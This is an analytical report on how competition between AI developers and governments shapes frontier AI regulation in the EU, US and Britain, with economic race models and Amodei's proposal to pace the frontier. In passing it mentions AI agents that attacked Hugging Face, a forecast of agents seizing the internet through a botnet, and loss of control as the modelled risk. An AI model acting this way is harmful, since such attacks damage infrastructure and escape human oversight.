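In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main change concerns "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, whether or not it involves a frontier model.

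Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the rules for most high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Smaller companies can submit simpler documents, and employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of AI training for their staff. But the Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places, by banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and giving the AI Office powers of inspection.

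The official reason for the delay, given in the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thinks the delay was inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. Some critics wanted the EU to loosen the Act much further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and the changes more cosmetic than real.

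The EU did not postpone its rules for frontier models, where competition with America and China is fiercest. Rivalry could still have weakened the Act, because the frontier rules fall mostly on American companies, while the high-risk rules fall on thousands of European ones. A government trying to protect its own industry would have made much the same choice.

Frontier developers benefited in February 2025 when the European Commission gave up on a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted to replace the EU's frontier rules with self-regulation. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. EU institutions resisted, and the rules survived in a reduced form.

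### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried several times to override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI:

| Date | Attempt | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar provision in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against "onerous" state laws | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
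| 20 March 2026 | A White House plan for a single national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| 4 June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Its sponsors split it into 11 bills |
| 1 July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk | One of its sponsors is rewriting it |

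The administration openly cites competition as a reason to restrict state AI laws. Its March plan would forbid states to regulate AI development at all. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, defended the plan by warning that 50 sets of state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

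Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in defeating the 2025 ban, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the June draft.

Pre-emption doesn't have to mean weaker rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and fined them up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike the states' fines, a daily fine of $1 million could eventually make the hypothetical $200 million precaution worth taking, because it would close the $100 million gap in 100 days. But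 the auditors would only have checked whether developers followed their own safety plans, and both the audits and the freeze on the broadest state powers would have expired after three years.

The executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not with catastrophe. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. The department's stated complaint was that the original law forced companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The case is therefore poor evidence about the fear of falling behind.

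The pressure mattered more for frontier safety in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with safety plans, incident reports and a right for whistleblowers to sue. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a senator with nearly 70% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

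As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state frontier AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to her changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so her version has a better chance in the new Congress, though President Trump could veto it.

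### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill that would have required those companies to hand over their models to the government's AI institute for testing, which is now voluntary. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that would also settle a dispute over copyright.

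Britain still has no such law. This case fits the theory best, because the reported motive was competition and the bill disappeared before anyone could find faults in its drafting. The evidence is second-hand, since the ministers did not publicly give competition as their reason. The Manchester Compact that Britain proposed in November could ease their worry if enough countries joined, because Britain would no longer be regulating alone.

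### How much would the rules cost?

The biggest estimate in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also a forecast for every kind of state AI law, of which the group counted 131 in 2025 alone, so it can't show what the frontier laws cost.

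Official figures are much smaller but measure a different cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission puts the extra cost of complying with the AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. Even the upper figure is under a tenth of one percent of the $100 million in computing power that SB 1047 used as its threshold. But a frontier developer has other duties, such as testing whether its models could help someone build weapons, which probably cost far more. The Commission carried out its main impact assessment in 2021, before the EU added the rules for general-purpose models, so it never estimated their cost. The debates over the American bills haven't included an official or independent estimate of the cost per frontier model either.

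A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that delay could cost a developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a developer assigns 40 people to the paperwork at $500,000 each and pays $5 million for audits. The total is $25 million a year, or 2.5% of the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train. Now suppose a rule also delays the model by six weeks, and the model would have earned $100 million a week in profit. The delay costs $600 million, or 24 times as much as the paperwork and audits. A disclosure law can be cheap because the developer never has to wait for anyone, while a ban on risky releases could be expensive even if it required very little paperwork.

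Evidence that existing rules delay releases is mostly anecdotal. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months after its US launch, and in 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Both cases mainly involved data protection, so they show that regulation can keep a product out of a market, but not that frontier safety rules do. Nobody has yet published a good measurement of how SB 53 or the EU's frontier duties affect releases, and enforcement in Europe only began in August.

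The threat to leave California is weak because SB 53 covers frontier developers even if they build their models elsewhere. OpenAI could move its offices to Texas and would still have to comply if it kept its Californian customers. Wiener made the same point about SB 1047. To avoid the law, a developer would have to give up those customers too, which would cost far more than $25 million a year. The threat is more believable when the market is small, or when a rule applies only where a company does its research.

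Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. The evidence for this is also thin. One study Abiri cites found that financial start-ups raised 15% more money after entering a regulatory "sandbox". But a sandbox lets companies try products under a regulator's guidance, which is unlike a ban on release. Abiri also cites 80% growth in European AI investment, but that happened during a worldwide boom, and investment might have grown faster without the AI Act.

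Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, makes a more modest argument. He told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of state AI laws in general, but the frontier laws impose their fullest duties only on large companies.

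### Money on both sides

Federal disclosures show that the leading developers quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million, though on many subjects besides AI. These sums cover only federal lobbying, so they exclude the campaigns against the state bills SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

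Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early figures don't cover the whole 2026 election, but the side that wanted lighter rules started with several times as much money.

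Developers would lobby against fines and audits even if they had no competitors, so their political spending shows that they care about the laws but not that fear of rivals changed them. The spending does add weight to warnings that investment will move to another jurisdiction, because the person warning a legislator may also be able to fund an opponent's campaign.

### Was rivalry the reason?

Some of the lost provisions had problems. To enforce a ban on "unreasonable" risk, a court would have had to judge a model's danger before anyone had agreed on how to measure it. Amodei and Anderljung et al. favour regulation, but even they have said that the strictest controls may have been premature for the models of 2023 and 2024. Newsom could therefore have vetoed SB 1047 for good reasons even if no other state had been competing for California's AI companies.

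That explanation works less well for New York's other changes. Cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million didn't correct a drafting error. And if lawmakers lacked evidence about the dangers, they had more reason to keep a broad duty to report near misses, which is one of the least burdensome ways to gather such evidence. These changes look like concessions to industry, though the public record doesn't show whether Hochul made them because she feared losing companies, wanted to match California or found the developers' objections convincing.

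State laws have become stricter in some ways. New York ended up with shorter deadlines and higher fines than California, and Illinois then added a yearly audit while the White House was trying to stop states from acting. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the industry's trade group asked for a veto. If competition between states were as strong as the developers' warnings suggest, each new law should have been milder than the last.

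So far the fear of falling behind seems to have had the most effect where a government could stop a law from passing, as in Britain and Utah. It has been less effective at removing duties already in force. Voters may also be starting to push for stricter safety standards. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined the two, and many people dislike data centres because of electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence that voters want stricter standards.

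## Can a common rule remove the penalty for caution, and when does it backfire?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a state that regulates alone worries about losing developers to other states. A common rule could remove that penalty by binding all the competitors at once. If three developers only promise to slow down, each can gain by breaking the promise, and each knows that the others can too. A law that makes all three slow down, with inspectors who are likely to catch violations, keeps any of them from falling behind the others.

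The effect of a common rule depends on how much competition speeds developers up. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate that speedup in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

### Three developers and one dangerous period

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The model has three developers, each with its own computers. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and better models speed up research. In an 18-month race, the second half of the progress takes about three months.

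The danger is that people lose control of an AI. It has two sources. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds to the danger because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both. The rate of disaster at any moment is

λ = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of the current model, *k* is the danger of each step forward and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Going slower therefore lets knowledge build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also leaves each model in use for longer. With Gan's numbers the benefit is usually larger.

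A disaster at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no disaster, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who tie wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

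| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month rule nearly halts capability research at first. But total computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so by the end each developer would be using about three and a half times as much for capability research as a racing developer uses at the start. Investors probably would not keep buying chips at that rate for companies whose models were barely improving. The 12-month rule is closer to what a legislature might pass, and it achieves about 40% of the reduction in risk.

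### Why they go so fast

Suppose the cumulative hazard (the sum of the risk over the whole period) would fall by *V* if all three developers took one more month. Under a common rule, the only cost of that month is the delay in profits, which lowers their value by 0.25%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile whenever *V* is above 0.25%.

A developer that waits a month alone reduces the hazard by only *V*/3, because the other two carry on. On top of the 0.25%, it loses another 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if *V*/3 is above 2.75%, so *V* must be above about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

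Gan attributes the difference to an externality and the contest for the prize. The externality arises because each developer's speed endangers all three, but it counts only its own loss. The contest's share of the difference depends on which force is removed first, because the two multiply. A developer that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65%.

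These shares also depend on the strength of the contest in the model, which Gan chose so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real developers race that hard, only what would have to be true if they did.

### The 75% is an assumption

The 75% chance of disaster is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also reports results for 25%. With the 25% input, the common rule lowers the chance of disaster to 3.8%, preventing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, and the externality explains more than half.

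Many people would put the danger lower still. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10%, although the questions were not about a race at full speed. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model never spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest. The calibration also fails if the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months. The figure of 69 months is therefore of little use to anyone who thinks the danger is a few percent, though the reasons for racing would still apply.

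The common rule in the model also maximises only the developers' combined payoff, so it sets the pace that a well-informed cartel would choose. Counting the deaths of bystanders would favour a slower pace, while including patients who might be cured if AI arrived sooner would favour a faster one.

### One careful developer

If a single developer slows down, the model gives these results. The chances of winning follow from Gan's formulas:

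| Share spent on capability research | Chance of disaster if one developer adopts it | That developer's chance of the prize | Chance of disaster if all three must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 1% | 6% |

Under the common rule, each developer's chance of the prize stays at one third. In the last row, the careful developer gives up almost all its chance of winning and achieves 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to modest restraint.

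A promise by all three developers to keep to the 69-month pace would not last either, because one that secretly finished a month early would gain 2.75% and lose about 0.08% through the extra danger. This result is more pessimistic than that of Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, because developers in Gan's model choose their speed once and can't punish a cheat.

The White House Accord does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still make the race safer if its audits led companies to do more safety work. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though developers would move everything else into capability research. This would reduce the risk more than one developer could by almost stopping. But the Accord doesn't require a minimum amount of safety work.

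Gan finds one other way to slow developers to the pace of the common rule, which is for all of them to publish their capability findings immediately so that nobody can get ahead. But real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan's model also leaves out misuse, which is the main worry about open models.

### Rules that bind the wrong company

A rule can bind every company of one type and still make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game between a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. Both can invest in safety, and the general developer decides first how much to invest. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

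In the simplest version, the general developer brings safety to a level *a* at a cost of *a*², and the specialist raises it to *b* at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Suppose that each receives revenue of 2*b*. (These numbers are invented, and they hold the division of revenue fixed.)

| Rule | General developer's level | Final level | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
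| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| The general developer must reach 1.1 and the specialist 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.39 | 3.16 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe, although it seems harmless because the specialist was already going beyond 1.8. The general developer can now skip safety work entirely and rely on the law to make the specialist do it. The specialist also loses most of its profit. In the third row, the law binds both companies, and both earn more than they did without it. Each would have been willing to invest more if it could have been sure that the other would too, and a common rule is supposed to provide that assurance.

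This is a problem for the popular view that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave the underlying models alone. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill, he objected that it ignored whether people were using AI in high-risk settings. A weak law that covered only those settings could backfire in this way. The state frontier laws regulate the developers of general-purpose models. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, regulating only that developer raises safety slightly.

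A law backfires in this way only if the general developer would do some safety work without it. That is realistic for reliability, which customers pay for. It is less realistic for safeguards against bioterrorism, where a developer that cared only about revenue might do nothing without a law.

### Races that a safety rule makes worse

Han, who worked on the race experiment with online participants, had earlier studied when regulation helps. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers racing over multiple rounds towards a large prize. Developers that skip precautions move *s* times as fast but risk a setback in which they lose everything. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

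If the prize is close and large, the results depend on the chance of a setback. With *s* = 1.5 they are:

| Chance that a careless developer suffers a setback | What developers end up doing | What would earn them most as a group | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skipping them | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Taking them | Helpful |
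| Above 78% | Take precautions | Taking them | None |

The lower cutoff of 33% comes from comparing earnings per round. Two careless developers finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn 50% more per round, and a one-in-three chance of losing everything exactly cancels that gain. The general formula is 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times as fast careless developers work. The upper cutoff, 1 − 1/(3*s*), is higher because a careful developer gets nothing when it meets a careless one. With more than two developers, the range in which regulation helps is wider.

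If the prize is far away, developers care more about steady income and mostly take precautions voluntarily. Han and colleagues find that when the danger is also low, developers can be too careful, and stricter monitoring makes things worse.

The 33% cutoff doesn't apply to catastrophic risk, because the model defines welfare as developers' average earnings and assumes a setback hurts only developers. If each setback also caused the public a loss nine times the developer's, the cutoff at *s* = 1.5 would fall from 33% to about 3%. The model is a better argument against strict rules for ordinary products, whose failures mostly hurt the companies that sell them.

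### The proposal to pace the frontier

The current campaign for a common rule began with AI companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including some senior executives, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from OpenAI that it hoped to contribute to the work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

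On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive turned the idea into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
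3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei argues for acting now because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

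He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He is not asking for a halt, so his plan is much closer to the 12-month rule in Gan's model than to the 69-month one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay within hours, but they endorsed different things. Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely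 to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release. Under his version, the race would continue as fast as before inside the companies, where the accidents of 2026 happened.

President Trump dismissed the warnings as being about "things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises some of them. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, and AI that improves itself would be subject to a speed limit. These powers go well beyond the pre-release test he proposed in June and would cover the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI.

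### Evaluators inside the companies

A common rule needs someone to check that companies follow it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. This arrangement is based on banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks.

Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR in October, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

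Evaluators can check how much computing power a training run used fairly easily, because the run leaves records that someone with an employee's access can compare with what the company reported. Deciding what counts as capability research is harder. If a developer trains a better programming model to automate safety experiments, the run is both capability and safety research, and a company that wanted to exceed its limit would call it safety work. A limit on total training computation would be easier to enforce than Gan's limit on research shares, but it would also restrict useful safety work.

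Rivals also need to know about models that a company hasn't released, since Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. But companies have good reasons to keep this information secret. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the evidence could have helped other developers go faster.

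Evaluators could avoid this problem by telling rivals only whether a company was within the limit. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same standard to both. But then everyone would have to rely on METR's judgment, and each company would have to trust it with secrets the other would want.

Evaluators also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either organisation's findings are wrong, and METR's inquiry into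 the Hugging Face attack was detailed and critical, but it concerned a competitor of Anthropic. A government that made evaluators compulsory could charge all developers a fee and assign the evaluators itself instead of letting developers choose them.

### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law may forbid the companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few types automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could easily look like one of these. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger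 the public.

The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead assesses their legal risk:

| Version | How firmly it binds | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Hardly at all | Low |
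| Developers agree with one another to pause | Firmly, if they include penalties | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Firmly | Lower, but still real |
| A law requires the pause | Fully | Almost none |

If companies privately agreed to a pause, the commitments, inspections and penalties that made the pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had conspired.

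A footnote in Amodei's essay, quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't need an exemption to work together legitimately on safety. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also have doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

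Part of this dispute arises because people are discussing different activities. Companies can probably share warnings about attacks or flaws under existing law. In 2014 the competition agencies issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing cyber threat information, and they could do the same for AI. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is legally much riskier. Official guidance would give only limited protection, because private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

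A law seems a better way to set a speed limit than a waiver, because it would bind developers that didn't want to cooperate and legislators would set its terms in public. A waiver would let the companies negotiate among themselves, and companies looking after their own profits would have no reason to consider anyone else's interests.

### Would it protect the leaders?

Critics of the plan suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep others out. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The newspaper cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently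 winning it. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

One reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This exemption answers the complaint about paperwork better than the one about leadership, because the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic are already above those thresholds.

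A common rule's effect on the leader's advantage depends on whether it limits speed or sets a checkpoint. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of the next. If a law halves everyone's speed, the follower needs twice as long to cover the same distance, so the lead grows to eight months. If the law instead holds each developer at a certain capability level until it can show that its safeguards work, and the leader needs six months to do so, the follower has time to catch up. A leader that cared only about its position would therefore prefer a speed limit. Amodei has asked for both, so his proposals don't show whether safety or competitive position is the stronger motive.

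Suspicion that a rule's supporters are self-interested is a good reason to let others write it, but not evidence that the danger is small. Yandle's Baptists may have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers supported the same restrictions.

### Fewer companies or a common rule

Most race models imply that fewer competitors would be safer. In Gan's baseline, the chance of disaster is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Taken alone, these figures would support mergers, but one or two companies in control of the most powerful AI could charge what they liked and would have great influence over governments.

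A common rule can avoid that choice. In the same model, three developers under a common rule have a 6% chance of disaster, far below the 53% for two that race. Even the rule that adds at most 12 months, with a 47% chance, does better than a merger. If the model is roughly right and governments can enforce the rule, they can keep several competitors and still have a safer industry.

Enforcement moves some of the power to the state, which creates the same risk of favouritism as any power to block a release. Governments also don't always want a developer to set its own limits, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

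### Rules that go out of date

Any rule for AI will soon be out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a law with a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Anthropic's framework would have officials review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with thresholds based on capability.

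That is sensible, but nobody has yet built much of what it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar plan from OpenAI and finds that it describes federal pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress overrides state laws and the tests then arrive late or soon become obsolete, the country could have weaker rules than it has now. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in force until the federal tests are working, or by making the override expire unless Congress renews the standards.

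### Developers that the rule doesn't reach

An American law would not slow developers in China, and an agreement with China remains uncertain. A rule that covers only some competitors can still give safety researchers extra time, but only a limited amount. Suppose that foreign developers are four months behind and an American law halves the speed of American ones. The foreign developers catch up in eight months, during which the Americans make only four months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain four months. If the law cuts speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts 16 months, but the gain is still four months. As long as foreign developers keep up their pace, the extra time can't exceed the original lead without letting them get ahead.

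Amodei wants an extra year or two. Mozilla estimates the lead over open-weight models at just over four months, which is far too short, while Trump's estimate of a year to a year and a half over China would allow part of it. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by restricting chip exports, protecting models from theft and stopping rivals from training on American models' answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would also show how much foreign developers depend on copying. If they depend on it heavily, slower progress by American developers would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than estimated.
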